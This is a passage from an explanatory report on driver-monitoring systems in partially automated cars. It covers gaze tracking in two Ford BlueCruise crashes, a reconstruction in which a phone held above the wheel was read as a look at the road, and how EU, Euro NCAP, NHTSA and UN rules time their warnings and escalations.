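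The Ford in the San Antonio crash saved one picture of its driver, two seconds before the impact. He is sitting upright and facing forward, with his head turned only slightly to the right. The gaze record for the last five seconds shows that at about that moment he was 1.2 seconds into a 1.6-second look at the centre screen. Judged by head position alone, he would have seemed attentive.

A gaze tracker measures the direction of the driver's gaze, and the carmaker has to decide which directions count as attention. Ford's software assigns each look to a zone, such as the windscreen, centre screen, instrument panel, front side windows or footwells, and counts only looks at the windscreen as attentive. A mirror check before a lane change therefore counts as a look away from the road, although it is part of driving well. Euro NCAP classes looks at the mirrors and instruments as "driving task"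 looks, and lets carmakers treat repeated ones differently from repeated looks at a phone.

Even a look in the right zone may be poor evidence of attention. In those last five seconds the San Antonio driver looked at the centre screen for 1.4 seconds, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.6, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.0 and the road for 0.2. The NTSB judged that the three looks at the road were too short for him to recognise the stopped Honda. Ford's software still rated him attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. As far as anyone can tell, the tracker measured his eyes correctly, and the error was in how Ford interpreted his glances. Deciding when to warn therefore includes deciding how long a look must last to count.

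Eye trackers sometimes produce no gaze data. In *Adaptive automation*, which had participants drive a short, easy simulated track, the tracker at times lost the driver's eyes, and it worked less well for some drivers than for others. Very dark sunglasses can also prevent tracking, depending on how much light they let through at the camera's wavelength.

### The phone above the steering wheel

For the last five seconds before the Philadelphia crash, the Ford recorded the driver's gaze as being in the windscreen zone, although the photograph appears to show a phone at the top of the steering wheel. The NTSB's investigators wanted to know how the software would have classified her gaze if she had been looking at a phone there.

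On 21 November 2024, at a Ford site in Dearborn, Michigan, investigators put a man in the driver's seat of a parked 2022 Mach-E. Ford made the monitoring system run as if the car were driving itself, and connected a screen that showed the camera's picture and the zone where the software placed his gaze. The investigators adjusted the steering column until the camera's view matched the crash photograph. They then posed the man so that his face, shoulders, forearms and fingers matched the photograph, with a phone in his hand and only its bottom edge visible to the camera.

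The investigators placed two markers near the bottom of the windscreen zone, two below the zone, and one on top of the steering wheel. Ford's tracker could be wrong by up to 4.1 degrees. The edge of the zone was 36 inches from the man's eyes, and at that distance the error is about 2.6 inches, so they kept the markers at least that far from the edge. The man looked at each target in turn and said "done", and they noted the zone. He did this without a phone, with a phone held horizontally, and with it held vertically.

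| Where the man looked | No phone | Phone held horizontally | Phone held vertically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the wheel, or the phone held there | Instruments | Windscreen | Windscreen |
| Bottom of the windscreen, left and right | Windscreen | Windscreen | Windscreen |
| Below the windscreen, right | Instruments | Instruments | Instruments |
| Below the windscreen, left | Instruments | Alternated between the two | Instruments |

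The software handled the markers well. Its result wavered only once, when the horizontal phone blocked the man's view and he had to move his head a long way to see the target. It also classed a look at the top of the wheel as a look away from the road when no phone was there. But when he looked at a phone in that position, it classed him as looking through the windscreen, probably because the phone stood higher than the marker it covered.

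This happens because the camera faces the driver and so cannot see anything between the top of the wheel and the windscreen. The software can estimate the line along which the eyes are pointing, but the phone and the road behind it lie on the same line, so a more accurate estimate would not show which one the driver is looking at. In principle, the software could tell them apart by comparing the two eyes, which turn inwards to look at something close. The angle between their lines of sight is about 5 degrees for a phone 70 centimetres away and almost zero for a distant car. Five degrees is hardly more than the largest error of Ford's tracker, so this method would need much better measurements of each eye. A carmaker could also try to recognise the phone itself, but that requires a camera that can see it.

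The reconstruction used only one man, three inches taller than the driver he stood in for, and the NTSB reports one result for each look. This is enough to show that Ford's system could classify a look at a phone as a look at the road. It doesn't show how often that would happen with other drivers and seating positions, or whether the Philadelphia driver was reading.

Other carmakers may not have closed the gap either. Euro NCAP gives points for detecting a phone held high on the left or right side of the wheel, or in front of the windscreen but off to one side. Its list leaves out the central part of the driver's view, so a car could presumably pass in every listed position and still miss a phone held directly between the driver's eyes and the road.

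### Eyelids

The same camera can measure the gap between the eyelids. Euro NCAP treats a closure of one to two seconds as a microsleep and one of three seconds or more as sleep. If the measurement is right, inferring that the driver isn't supervising is about as safe as any inference in this field, since nobody can supervise a car with their eyes shut. But drivers also lower their eyelids when they look down. In the San Antonio photograph, the driver's left eye appears closed and his right eye partly open, although the gaze record shows him looking at the centre screen. A system that relied on his eyelids at that moment might have wrongly classified him as falling asleep.

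Closed eyes are much stronger evidence of sleep than open eyes are of attention. Drowsiness builds up before the eyes close for long, so Euro NCAP also awards points for detecting it earlier, by the time a driver would score above 7 on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, a nine-point self-rating of sleepiness. Alcohol can impair a driver without closing their eyes. The drunk driver in the photograph from the Philadelphia crash has both eyes open.

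An older way to detect drowsiness is to look for uneven steering. Ford sells a feature that does this, separate from the gaze camera, but it works only while the driver is steering by hand, so it doesn't help under BlueCruise. Ford did not design the Mach-E's camera to detect drowsiness or impairment. When a person drives, the car's movements constantly provide evidence of how alert they are. A Level 2 system takes over those movements, so the evidence has to come mostly from the driver's face.

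### Watching the hazard and still hitting it

Even a monitor that tracked drivers' eyes perfectly would have missed the problem that Trent Victor and colleagues found in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018). In three test-track experiments, 106 drivers supervised a highly reliable automated car for 30 minutes as it followed another vehicle. The vehicle in front then moved out of the lane, revealing either a stationary car or a garbage bag that the driver had to act to avoid.

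Reminders to supervise kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28 percent) crashed while looking at the object, despite explicit instructions about the system's limits and their own duties. Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to a mismatch of expectations, in which the drivers saw the object but did not understand in time that they, not the car, had to deal with it.

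The 28 percent figure may not hold on real roads. It could be lower there, because people on a test track may trust the experimenters to keep them safe, and some may have thought a garbage bag was safe to drive over. It could also be higher, because these drivers had used the automation for only half an hour, and owners have much longer to come to rely on it. The result also undermines any rule that treats eyes on the road and hands on the wheel as sufficient supervision, because these drivers had both.

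*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* describes a milder version of the same thing in a driving simulator. Drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later, and with less time left before a collision, when the car was driving itself than when they drove by hand. Yet the study found only one difference in how soon they first looked at a hazard, and that may have been due to chance. Someone who measured only when these drivers first looked would have had little reason to think that the automation delayed their responses.

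### Cognitive distraction

Cognitive distraction means thinking about something other than driving, whether or not the eyes stay on the road. Mind-wandering on a dull drive is one example. A gaze camera misses this, and also misses the different problem on Victor's test track, where drivers may have been thinking hard about the object while still expecting the car to brake.

The 2026 requirements mostly leave out cognitive distraction. The NTSB's report lists it as a form of distraction, along with visual and motor distraction, but the minimum requirements of H-26-4 do not cover it. Euro NCAP divides its 25 points for driver monitoring among looks away from the road, phone use, drowsiness, other impairment, sleep and unresponsiveness. A car can therefore earn all 25 without being able to detect that a driver facing the road is distracted by planning a meeting.

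Software may be able to detect mental distraction indirectly by looking for an unusually narrow spread of gaze, since drivers who are busy with a mental task tend to look more fixedly at the middle of the road and check their mirrors less. But a driver on an empty motorway may look straight ahead for good reason, and a system like Ford's, which counts only looking at the windscreen as attentive, would rate the narrow pattern as better attention. Impairment detection may pick up some of the worst cases, but a sober, rested driver can still be absent-minded. The on-road experiment with electrodes came closer to measuring mental state itself, but few people would wear electrodes for everyday driving.

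### How to judge a substitute

Anyone choosing among these signs needs to know how often each one is present when attention is not. Let *p* again be the share of time in which the driver is not supervising. Let *a* be the share of supervised time in which the sign is present, and *b* the share of unsupervised time in which it is present. Among all the moments when the car detects the sign and stays quiet, the driver is not supervising in this share:

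*pb* / (*pb* + (1 − *p*)*a*)

Suppose *p* is one quarter and *a* is 0.95. If the sign is present in half of the unsupervised time (*b* = 0.5), as might be true of a hand on the wheel, the driver is still not supervising in 15 percent of the moments when the monitor is quiet. If *b* is 0.05, that share falls below 2 percent. If *b* equals *a*, it is 25 percent, the same as with no monitor. These values of *a* and *b* are invented, and measuring *b* properly requires better evidence of attention to compare the sign with. Researchers usually get that evidence by checking whether drivers respond to a hazard, as Victor's group did.

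Designers also want a high *a*. If attentive drivers often fail to show the sign, they will get warnings they don't deserve, which gives them a reason to look for a way around the system.

A sign therefore also has to be hard to produce on purpose. The value of *b* for drivers who have never thought about the monitor is a poor guide to its value for drivers who want to defeat it. A weight on the wheel takes a moment to attach and pushes *b* close to 1 for the whole journey. A phone held above the wheel does the same for gaze, but only while the driver holds it there and reads it.

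Apart from that gap, gaze is harder to fake, because the easiest way to satisfy the camera is to look at the road. A driver who does so has a chance of seeing what is on it, which a weight on the steering wheel does not provide. That chance is fairly good, even for people who expect too much of the car. In the slides *How do we know the driver is in the loop* (2020), Victor's co-author Mikael Ljung Aust, of Volvo Cars, compared the trust of drivers who crashed and drivers who didn't. Of the 76 drivers, 55 did not crash.

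## Setting the point at which the car warns the driver

A car that tracks its driver's gaze also needs a threshold for how much looking away triggers a warning. Drivers look away from the road often, and many of those looks have a good reason, such as checking a mirror. A low threshold makes the car keep warning attentive drivers, while a high one makes it warn inattentive drivers too late. The main rules differ on the number of seconds, which looks count, and how long a driver must look back at the road before the count restarts.

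### The competing rules

The EU's General Safety Regulation requires new vehicles to have an advanced driver distraction warning (ADDW), and Euro NCAP awards points for a similar one. The two Fords that crashed used Ford's own rule for when to warn the driver. The fourth entry in the table, a 2013 NHTSA guideline, is advice for companies that design in-car screens. It does not cover warnings, but researchers and investigators often use its two-second limit as a benchmark.

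| Rule | Looks that count | One long look | Repeated short looks | What restarts the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU law (ADDW) | Low in the cabin | 3.5 s at 50 km/h or more; 6 s at 20 km/h or more | Not covered | A look elsewhere, if it outlasts a tolerance the carmaker sets (at least 0.05 s) |
| Euro NCAP, July 2026 | Anywhere but the road ahead | 3 to 4 s | 10 s in total within 30 s | A look at the road long enough to take in the situation |
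| Ford's 2022 system | Anywhere but the windscreen | 5 s | Not covered | A look at the windscreen of 0.2 s |
| NHTSA guideline, 2013 | Away from the road during a task on a device | 2 s | 12 s in total per task | Not applicable |

The EU's figures come from the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/...* (2023). They are upper limits, so a carmaker may warn sooner. The carmaker may also take an extra 1.5 seconds in "non-nominal" situations, where something about the driver, the car or the surroundings makes tracking harder, within bounds it has declared in advance. At motorway speed, a car in such a situation can therefore comply while taking 5 seconds to warn its driver, the same time Ford's system took.

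The annex divides the driver's surroundings into three areas, as seen from a standard eye position, and requires a warning only when the driver looks into Area 3. Area 1 covers the roof and anything more than 55 degrees to the left or right of straight ahead. Area 2 is the windscreen and windows, plus a margin of 10 degrees around them. Area 3 is whatever remains below a plane that slopes 30 degrees downward from the eyes, which includes the driver's lap, the gear lever and usually most of the centre console. The rule doesn't require a warning when a driver stares out of a side window or turns to talk to someone in the back. A phone at the top of the steering wheel, where the Philadelphia driver seems to have held hers, would probably fall within the 10-degree margin below the windscreen, so looking at it wouldn't have to trigger a warning either.

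Euro NCAP calls a single look away of 3 to 4 seconds a long distraction. A short distraction is a series of brief looks away that together leave the driver unaware of the traffic. Euro NCAP defines this as 10 seconds of looking away within 30 seconds, but also gives points for other ways of detecting it. Looks at the mirrors and instruments count in both categories, but a carmaker earns points for them only if the car does something besides sounding a warning, such as preparing to brake earlier.

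The NHTSA guideline differs in judging a task rather than a driver. Laxton, Oliveira and colleagues (2022) summarise its test in *Technical support to assess the upgrades necessary to the advanced driver distraction*, a study for the European Commission by the research organisation TRL and the engineering company fka. Twenty-four people perform a task, such as entering an address, and at least 21 of them must meet three conditions. For each person, no more than 15 percent of glances away from the road may last over 2 seconds, the average glance may not exceed 2 seconds, and the glances may not total more than 12 seconds. Laxton and colleagues note that the evidence behind these figures is unclear.

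At the San Antonio driver's speed of nearly 75 mph, a car covers about 220 feet in 2 seconds, 380 feet in 3.5 seconds and 550 feet in 5 seconds.

Some evidence suggests that danger begins before any of the warnings. The NTSB cites a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens in which people drove by hand and occasionally looked back at the road to find a hazard about 2.5 seconds from a collision. After glances into the car of more than 1.6 seconds, drivers took 2 seconds on average to respond and crashed more often. After glances of less than 1.1 seconds, they took 1.5 seconds on average and nobody crashed. Most real hazards give drivers more time, but if safety in an emergency were the only concern, a warning threshold of 3 seconds would be hard to defend.

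### The San Antonio record under each rule

The San Antonio driver's gaze record is incomplete but still a useful test of these rules. The Ford's monitoring module stored only the last five seconds, in steps of a fifth of a second. The best evidence for the time before that is the two alerts the car gave, 29 and 8 seconds before impact. Each alert means that he had just looked away for at least 5 seconds without a break.

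| Seconds before impact | Where he was looking | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| 34 to 29 | Away from the road | 5 s |
| 29 to 13 | Not known | 16 s |
| 13 to 8 | Away from the road | 5 s |
| 8 to 5 | Not known | 3 s |
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Centre screen | 1.4 s |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road | 0.4 s |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Centre screen | 1.6 s |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road | 0.4 s |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Centre screen | 1.0 s |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road | 0.2 s |

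The first two looks away may have been longer than the table shows. If the driver was looking at the instrument panel, Ford's system would have shown a silent message after 5 seconds and added a chime after 8. The data record only the chime. But he said he had been following directions on the centre screen, so 5 seconds is more likely. The 1.4-second look may also have begun before the recording did.

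The NTSB adds the two long looks to the 4 seconds in the final record and concludes that the driver looked away for 14 to 20 seconds of the last 30. The total is right, but it covers the last 34 to 37 seconds. The first alert sounded 29 seconds before impact, so only the last second of the look that caused it falls within the final 30 seconds. The recorded looks within those 30 seconds total 10 to 13 seconds, though he may have looked away at other times too.

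Here is when each rule would have produced a warning, if each long look lasted exactly 5 seconds.

| Rule | Warnings during the two long looks (seconds before impact) | Warning in the last 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's 2 s, used as a trigger | 32 and 11 | None |
| Euro NCAP, one long look | 31 to 30, and 10 to 9 | None |
| EU law, 3.5 s | 30.5 and 9.5 | None, with a short tolerance |
| Ford's 2022 system | 29 and 8 | None |
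| Euro NCAP, 10 s in 30 | 8 at the latest, if nothing restarted the count | Depends on what restarts the count |

The EU row is hypothetical because the law doesn't apply in Texas. The law also lets a carmaker switch ADDW off while a Level 2 system with "appropriate" monitoring of its own is running, without defining "appropriate". The screen would also have to lie in Area 3, which begins 30 degrees below eye level. That is about 40 centimetres down at a distance of 70 centimetres, so the top of a tall screen might not qualify.

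Every rule that limits the length of a single look would have triggered a warning for both of his long looks, and the stricter rules would have done so one to three seconds before Ford's system did. The earlier warnings would have been a small gain, because even the alert 8 seconds before impact left him nearly 900 feet of road.

None of the single-look rules would have triggered a warning for the driver in the last five seconds. His longest look at the screen lasted 1.6 seconds, within even NHTSA's limit, but he looked at the screen for four of those five seconds.

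The outcome under the 10-in-30 rule depends on whether the driver looked at the road for long enough to restart the count during the 16 seconds between the first alert and the second long look. If he did not, the two long looks add up to 10 seconds when Ford's second alert sounded. If he did, the count starts again at the second long look and has reached only 9 seconds at impact, so the car gives no warning. With a second look of 8 seconds, the same count would reach 10 about 2.6 seconds before impact, which is too late to stop.

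The crash therefore supports a rule on accumulated glances less strongly than the NTSB suggests, because the rule would have added at most one warning to those the driver received. The case for the rule is stronger if the pattern of his last five seconds began much earlier, as the NTSB suspected. Someone who looks away 80 percent of the time accumulates 10 seconds of looking away in 12.5 seconds, and Ford's system would never have warned the driver about that pattern, however long he kept it up.

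### How long a look back should count

A 0.2-second look at the windscreen, a single step in the recording, reset Ford's timer. (Ford told the NTSB that the system requires a longer look after an alert for looking somewhere far from the road, such as the floor, but that this is unusual.) A driver who repeatedly reads a message for 4.8 seconds and glances up for 0.2 can go an hour without a warning while looking away from the road 96 percent of the time.

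Shortening the limit barely helps if a brief look back resets the clock. With a limit of 3.5 seconds, a driver could look away for 3.4 seconds and back for 0.2, and still spend 94 percent of the time looking away. The EU rule tries to prevent the crudest version of this by requiring that a brief look out of Area 3 and back does not reset the clock, but it lets the carmaker decide how brief. The minimum tolerance is 50 milliseconds, about the time the eyes take to jump from one point to another. At that setting, each of the San Antonio driver's 0.4-second looks at the road would have restarted the clock. With a tolerance of half a second, the clock would have kept running and the car would have warned the driver in the last second and a half.

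A limit on total time looking away is much harder to get around, since a limit of 10 seconds in any 30 lets a driver look away at most a third of the time. But the total also needs a rule for when it resets, and if it resets too easily, drivers can get around this limit too. The NTSB reports that Euro NCAP resets the total after a 2-second look at the road. If so, a driver who repeatedly looked away for 2.9 seconds and back for 2 would never reach either limit, and would spend 59 percent of the time looking away.

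Euro NCAP's July 2026 protocol doesn't contain that reset. An episode ends when the driver has looked at the road "long enough for the driver to fully interpret the road situation", and the protocol gives no number for this. Elsewhere it sets 2 seconds as the minimum time a car must keep its collision warning or emergency braking on a more sensitive setting after a distraction ends. The NTSB cited the October 2025 version, so its figure may come from there or from the separate bulletin on how laboratories run the tests.

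The time drivers need to spot a hazard depends on what they expect to see, according to laboratory studies that the NTSB cites. In one, people watched short clips of road scenes, half of which contained a hazard. Younger viewers needed about a quarter of a second to detect hazards with 80 percent accuracy, and older viewers needed nearly half a second. In another study, where only 1 percent of scenes contained a hazard, people who saw the scenes briefly missed 57 percent of sudden, obvious hazards. A nearly empty motorway at ten in the evening is much more like the second study. The San Antonio driver's looks of 0.4 seconds might have been enough for somebody who expected a stopped car, but he had no reason to expect one.

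Another approach gives drivers credit for looking back at the road without erasing the time they spent looking away. Laxton and colleagues describe a theory of minimum required attention by Katja Kircher and Christer Ahlstrom, which treats drivers as attentive as long as they gather enough information for the situation they are in. In the software based on this theory, each thing the driver needs to watch has a buffer that fills while the driver looks at it and drains while they don't. The driver counts as inattentive when any buffer is empty. The road ahead always has a buffer, and others, such as one for the mirrors at a slip road, are added or removed as the surroundings change.

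A simple version has one buffer for the road, which holds 2 seconds, drains by one second for every second the driver looks away and refills at the same rate. Even if the San Antonio driver had started the last five seconds with a full buffer, his first look at the screen would have drained it to 0.6. His next look at the road would have raised it to 1.0, and it would have run out during his second look at the screen, 2.2 seconds before impact. To keep the buffer from running out over time, a driver has to look at the road at least half the time, however quick the glances. These sizes and rates are invented, however, and Laxton and colleagues point out that the theory doesn't supply them. Whoever chooses them faces the same problem as someone choosing a simple limit in seconds.

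### Missed lapses and false alarms

Many attentive drivers look away for a second or two, and some lapses in attention are no longer than that. Any warning threshold will therefore miss some lapses and produce some false alarms.

Suppose that in ten hours of driving, a person looks away from the road 3,000 times for ordinary reasons, such as checking a mirror or the speed, and 100 times because they have stopped supervising the car. Of the ordinary looks, 10 percent last more than 2 seconds, 1 percent more than 3.5 seconds and 0.1 percent more than 5 seconds. Of the lapses, 90 percent last more than 2 seconds, 60 percent more than 3.5 seconds and 30 percent more than 5 seconds. These numbers are made up, but the general pattern is realistic, because long looks make up a much larger share of lapses than of ordinary looks.

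| Threshold | Lapses caught | Lapses missed | False alarms | Share of warnings that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 90 | 10 | 300 | 77% |
| 3.5 s | 60 | 40 | 30 | 33% |
| 5 s | 30 | 70 | 3 | 9% |

If the car warns the driver after 2 seconds, it catches nearly every lapse but also gives a false alarm every two minutes. Only one ordinary look in ten lasts that long, but there are thirty ordinary looks for every lapse. If the car waits 5 seconds, it gives a false alarm about every three hours but misses most of the lapses. Better eye tracking would not change these numbers, because the example already assumes that the car measures every look perfectly. Real systems also make errors, such as mistaking a look in the mirror for a look at the screen.

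If three out of four warnings are false, a sensible driver will start to ignore them and will be slower to look up when one is right. Laxton and colleagues warn that false alerts make drivers less willing to accept these systems and may lead them to switch the alerts off, which would lose the safety benefit. This is plausible, but they don't measure how many drivers do it or at what rate of false alarms.

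In the example, the 3.5-second system catches 60 lapses per driver if everyone leaves it on. The 2-second system catches 90 per driver who keeps it on, so it catches fewer lapses overall once more than a third of drivers have switched it off.

A driver can also find a warning pointless when the car was right to give it. At a June 2022 meeting on the EU rule, carmakers' representatives called behaviour that could lead to a crash an "abstract threat", and the same behaviour while something dangerous is happening on the road a "concrete threat". Nearly every four-second look at a phone is only an abstract threat, since the road usually turns out to be clear. A driver who is warned about one looks up, sees nothing wrong, and finds it hard to tell the correct warning from a false alarm. Each time, the driver becomes a little more convinced that the chime doesn't matter. Drivers may then become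 complacent about the warnings in much the same way as they do about the automation.

The rules contain several compromises meant to keep drivers from losing patience. The EU requires a warning only when the driver looks low in the cabin, which excludes mirrors and most looks at traffic, and it allows longer looks at low speed. Its test adds half a second for measurement uncertainty, so a car passes if it warns within 4 seconds at the higher speeds and 6.5 seconds at the lower ones. Drivers may switch off the warning or the whole system, but whatever they switch off must come back on the next time they start the car. This limits the harm when a driver switches it off in irritation, although a determined driver can do so on every trip.

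Euro NCAP lets a carmaker give drivers the option to acknowledge the first distraction warning and suppress later ones for the rest of the journey, provided the car also responds to distraction in other ways. In a car with this option, the San Antonio driver could have acknowledged the alert 29 seconds before impact and never heard the one at 8 seconds. The car would still have had to make its collision warning or braking more sensitive while he looked away. Whether this is a good trade depends on how well those systems handle a stopped car at 75 mph, and the 2022 Ford's handled it badly.

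### Why the EU began with long looks

The EU's threshold is lenient compared with the research, and it does not cover the pattern in the San Antonio driver's last five seconds. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 13.7.2023* (2023) gives the reasons in its recitals, the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law. The Commission argues that drivers vary widely and sit in different positions, and that the technology is still fairly immature. It concludes that requirements should be "realistic and attainable" and leave room for innovation, so the rule covers only long visual distraction.

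The study by Laxton and colleagues, which included a draft of the rule, describes the evidence available to the Commission. They found no agreement, in the literature or among carmakers and suppliers, about the right threshold or about whether to include intermittent distraction, the EU's term for repeatedly looking back and forth. Some research supported limits as short as 2 seconds. One review they cite mentions a criterion of 46 metres travelled without looking at the road, which takes about 1.4 seconds at the San Antonio driver's speed. Carmakers were still trying to make their systems accurate at thresholds longer than 2 seconds. In an earlier round of consultation, every carmaker had reported more false alarms and more missed distractions than it wanted.

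Laxton and colleagues also concluded that they could not yet propose a test to show that a system works for a wide enough range of people. They recommended instead that carmakers supply evidence that their systems work for a representative part of the European population, and that approval authorities spot-check the basic functions. The Commission adopted both ideas. As a result, the official test, like the rule, involves only single, uninterrupted looks. Before each look, the system must have rated the test driver as not distracted for at least 15 seconds, so the test cannot include anything like the San Antonio pattern.

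The NTSB treats the EU mandate and Euro NCAP's requirements as proof that the technology is mature, and wants US rules to cover accumulated glances from the start. But there is a good reason to start with a modest rule. Euro NCAP can set difficult requirements because a carmaker that fails them only loses points, whereas a legal minimum has to be achievable for every new van and cheap hatchback. If the rule leads to constant false alarms, drivers across a whole continent learn to switch the warnings off. The case for a modest rule becomes weaker, though, every year that cars on sale earn points for detecting short distraction.

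The EU rule was meant as a first stage. Its recitals commit the Commission to adopting further requirements by July 2027, as the technology allows, and list intermittent distraction first. The list also includes body movements such as turning to look behind, technical means of avoiding distraction, and other kinds of distraction, such as cognitive distraction. The present rule already lets carmakers add warnings based on other signs.

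As of October 2026, the deadline is nine months away. The European Commission's *ADDW Q&A* (2025) answers questions from industry and others about applying the existing rule, so it contains little about progress on the next one. To cover intermittent distraction, the Commission will need to choose a limit on the total time a driver looks away from the road and specify how long a look back must last before the count restarts. Euro NCAP's July 2026 protocol gives no number for the length of that look back.

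## Deciding what the car does when the driver is not attending

Once a car detects that its driver is looking away, it can respond in several ways, which differ in how much they still depend on the driver.

| Response | What the driver still has to do | What the car has to get right |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Notice it, look up, understand the road and act | Detecting the lapse |
| Stronger warning | The same | Detecting that the first warning failed |
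| Earlier automatic braking | Deal with any hazard the car misses | Detecting the hazard |
| Lockout, which ends the automation or blocks its reuse | Drive by hand | Telling repeated lapses from false alarms |
| Controlled stop | Nothing | Steering, slowing down and choosing a place to stop |

The lockout is hard to place in this order because it turns off the assistance when the driver supervises poorly, then relies on the same person to steer. A controlled stop depends on the driver least, but few people would accept a car that stopped on the motorway because they looked at a phone for four seconds. Carmakers and rule makers therefore combine these responses into an escalation, a fixed sequence of responses that get stronger if the driver does not react.

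### Three escalation sequences

According to the NTSB, Ford's 2022 BlueCruise gives the driver a message and a chime after 5 unbroken seconds of looking away from the windscreen. If the driver is looking at the instrument panel, the chime comes 3 seconds after the message. The car then adds a continuous sound and a signal that the driver can feel, and finally it brakes. It slows to 10 km/h if it detects the lane lines and no vehicle ahead, and it stops completely if it can't detect the lines.

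UNECE, the UN's economic commission for Europe, hosts international negotiations on vehicle rules. Its *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) applies to "driver control assistance systems", which are Level 2 systems. The original text, in force since September 2024, sets the latest time for each step, and a carmaker may make the car act sooner or skip steps. Above 10 km/h, the car must give an "eyes-on request" after the driver has looked away for at most 5 seconds. The request is a visual message with a sound or a signal the driver can feel, though the message alone is enough if the car can confirm that the driver has seen it. Within 3 more seconds the car must intensify the request. Within another 5 it must give a "direct control alert", which tells the driver to take over the steering, or the steering and speed, immediately. If the driver still does nothing, the car must begin to bring itself to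 a safe stop no later than 10 seconds after it first intensified the request.

To earn Euro NCAP's points, a car has to respond faster. It should warn the driver as soon as it classes them as distracted, which happens after a single look away from the road of 3 to 4 seconds. It may class the driver as unresponsive if their gaze hasn't returned to the road 3 seconds after the warning, or if their eyes have been closed for 6 seconds. It then gives another warning and, within 5 seconds, starts an "emergency function" that keeps the car in its lane and slows it to a stop or to less than 10 km/h.

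The table compares the sequences for a driver who looks away and never looks back. The UN and Euro NCAP columns assume the carmaker takes the maximum time allowed.

| Seconds after the driver looks away | Ford, 2022 | UN Regulation No. 171 | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | | Collision warning or braking becomes more sensitive |
| 4 | | | Warning |
| 5 | First alert | Eyes-on request | |
| 7 | | | Driver classed as unresponsive |
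| 8 | Chime, if the first alert was silent | Stronger request | |
| 12 | | | Car begins to stop |
| 13 | | Direct control alert | |
| 18 | | Car begins to stop | |
| Time not published | Continuous alert, then braking | | |

At 130 km/h, a common motorway limit in Europe, a car covers 430 metres in 12 seconds and 650 metres in 18. If it then slows by 2 metres per second every second, it needs another 18 seconds and about 330 metres to stop. These sequences can help a driver who has fainted on a clear road, but they are far too slow for a hazard already in view. The stopped Honda in San Antonio was visible for about 12 seconds. A driver who looked away just as it appeared and never looked back would have hit it before the UN sequence reached the direct control alert.

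A driver who responds to the early steps also never reaches the later ones. The San Antonio driver looked up after both of his alerts, so each time the sequence ended at its first step and started over at the next lapse. The driver in the Williston crash responded to Tesla's hands-on warnings in much the same way. The stronger alerts and the braking can affect drivers like these only as a threat.

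Under the UNECE regulation, carmakers must have a strategy for repeated short looks away, such as requiring a longer look back at the road or giving the eyes-on request at once. But the regulation leaves the details to the carmaker, and the shortest look back it accepts is 200 milliseconds, the same as in Ford's 2022 system.

### Hands off the wheel

The UN regulation has a second sequence of warnings, for drivers whose hands are off the wheel. The car must ask the driver to hold the wheel after 5 seconds, or after 10 if it can confirm that the driver is not looking away. Within 10 more seconds, it must add a sound or a signal the driver can feel. If the driver still hasn't responded, it must begin to stop within another 10 seconds. Ford's hands-free mode would not comply, because the regulation allows no more than 10 seconds before the first request. The original text has blank paragraphs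 reserved for hands-off rules.

An amended version, the 02 series, changes this. According to *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), by the European road safety campaign group ETSC, it allows cars to start manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation, with hands off the wheel on motorways and hands on elsewhere. The UN committee responsible adopted the series in June 2026, according to *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026), a summary on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations.

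Hands-free driving gives the car one less sign that the driver is ready, so the car relies more on the eyes-on sequence. Norway's representative on the UN working party that drafted the series welcomed its improvements to driver monitoring, but worried that its other changes would bring these systems too close to automated driving, in which the driver may stop supervising.

The working party has also considered relaxing an earlier version, the 01 series. A proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) would let cars withhold hands-on requests on "highway-like" roads at up to 130 km/h. The working party adopted an amended proposal in May and sent it for a vote in November 2026. France had said that the highway-like category was meant only for the 02 series, so the amended proposal may no longer include it.

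### The evidence behind the timings

The UN regulation gives no reasons for its intervals, such as why a second request comes 3 seconds after the first, or a direct control alert 5 seconds after that. Delegates have asked similar questions about the regulation as a whole. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026) records that in January 2026 China's representative asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and whether anyone had evaluated or surveyed their effects before amending them. Norway asked something similar. The task force's chair answered that each new series added uses for the systems and was not meant to correct safety deficiencies in the previous one. The chair of the working party said the group would welcome safety data from any delegation. This suggests that the delegates had little data on how well the sequences work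 when they voted to extend what the systems may do.

An experiment could settle whether the first alert should ever be silent. Ford presumably reasons that a driver who is already looking at the instrument panel will see a message there. The NTSB nevertheless recommended that Ford use more than one kind of signal from the first alert onwards, at intervals that minimize the time drivers spend looking away. A silent message also gives a driver who is reading the panel one more thing to read, whereas a driver can hear a chime without looking at the panel.

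A useful comparison of two sequences would need to measure how quickly drivers look up, whether they respond to a hazard, and how long they keep watching after an alert. In Victor's test-track study, reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road, but more than a quarter of the drivers still crashed. In San Antonio, the alerts brought the driver's eyes back, but he soon looked away again.

### Braking earlier instead of warning

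A car can also prepare to act sooner without disturbing the driver. Euro NCAP awards points if the collision warning, the emergency braking or both come at least 200 milliseconds earlier for a distracted driver than for an attentive one. The car must switch to this more sensitive setting within 1 second of any continuous look away from the road. The setting must cover at least a stationary car, a stationary motorcyclist and a slower car ahead. The driver may not switch it back by hand.

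The driver may not notice this response, because there is no chime or message and on most journeys no collision is close enough to trigger the brakes. Yet interventions such as this account for 17.5 of the 25 points for driver monitoring, and warnings account for the other 7.5.

At 130 km/h, a car travels 36.1 metres per second, so 200 milliseconds is worth 7.2 metres. The value of braking 7.2 metres earlier depends on how late the car would otherwise have braked. Suppose the brakes slow the car by 8 metres per second every second, which is close to full braking on a dry road. The speed *v* at impact follows from

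*v*² = *v*₀² − 2*ad*

where *v*₀ is the speed before braking, *a* is the deceleration and *d* is the braking distance. Another 7.2 metres of braking takes 2 × 8 × 7.2, or about 116, off the square of the impact speed in metres per second. An impact that would have happened at 38 km/h is avoided altogether, but one that would have happened at 100 km/h still happens at 92.

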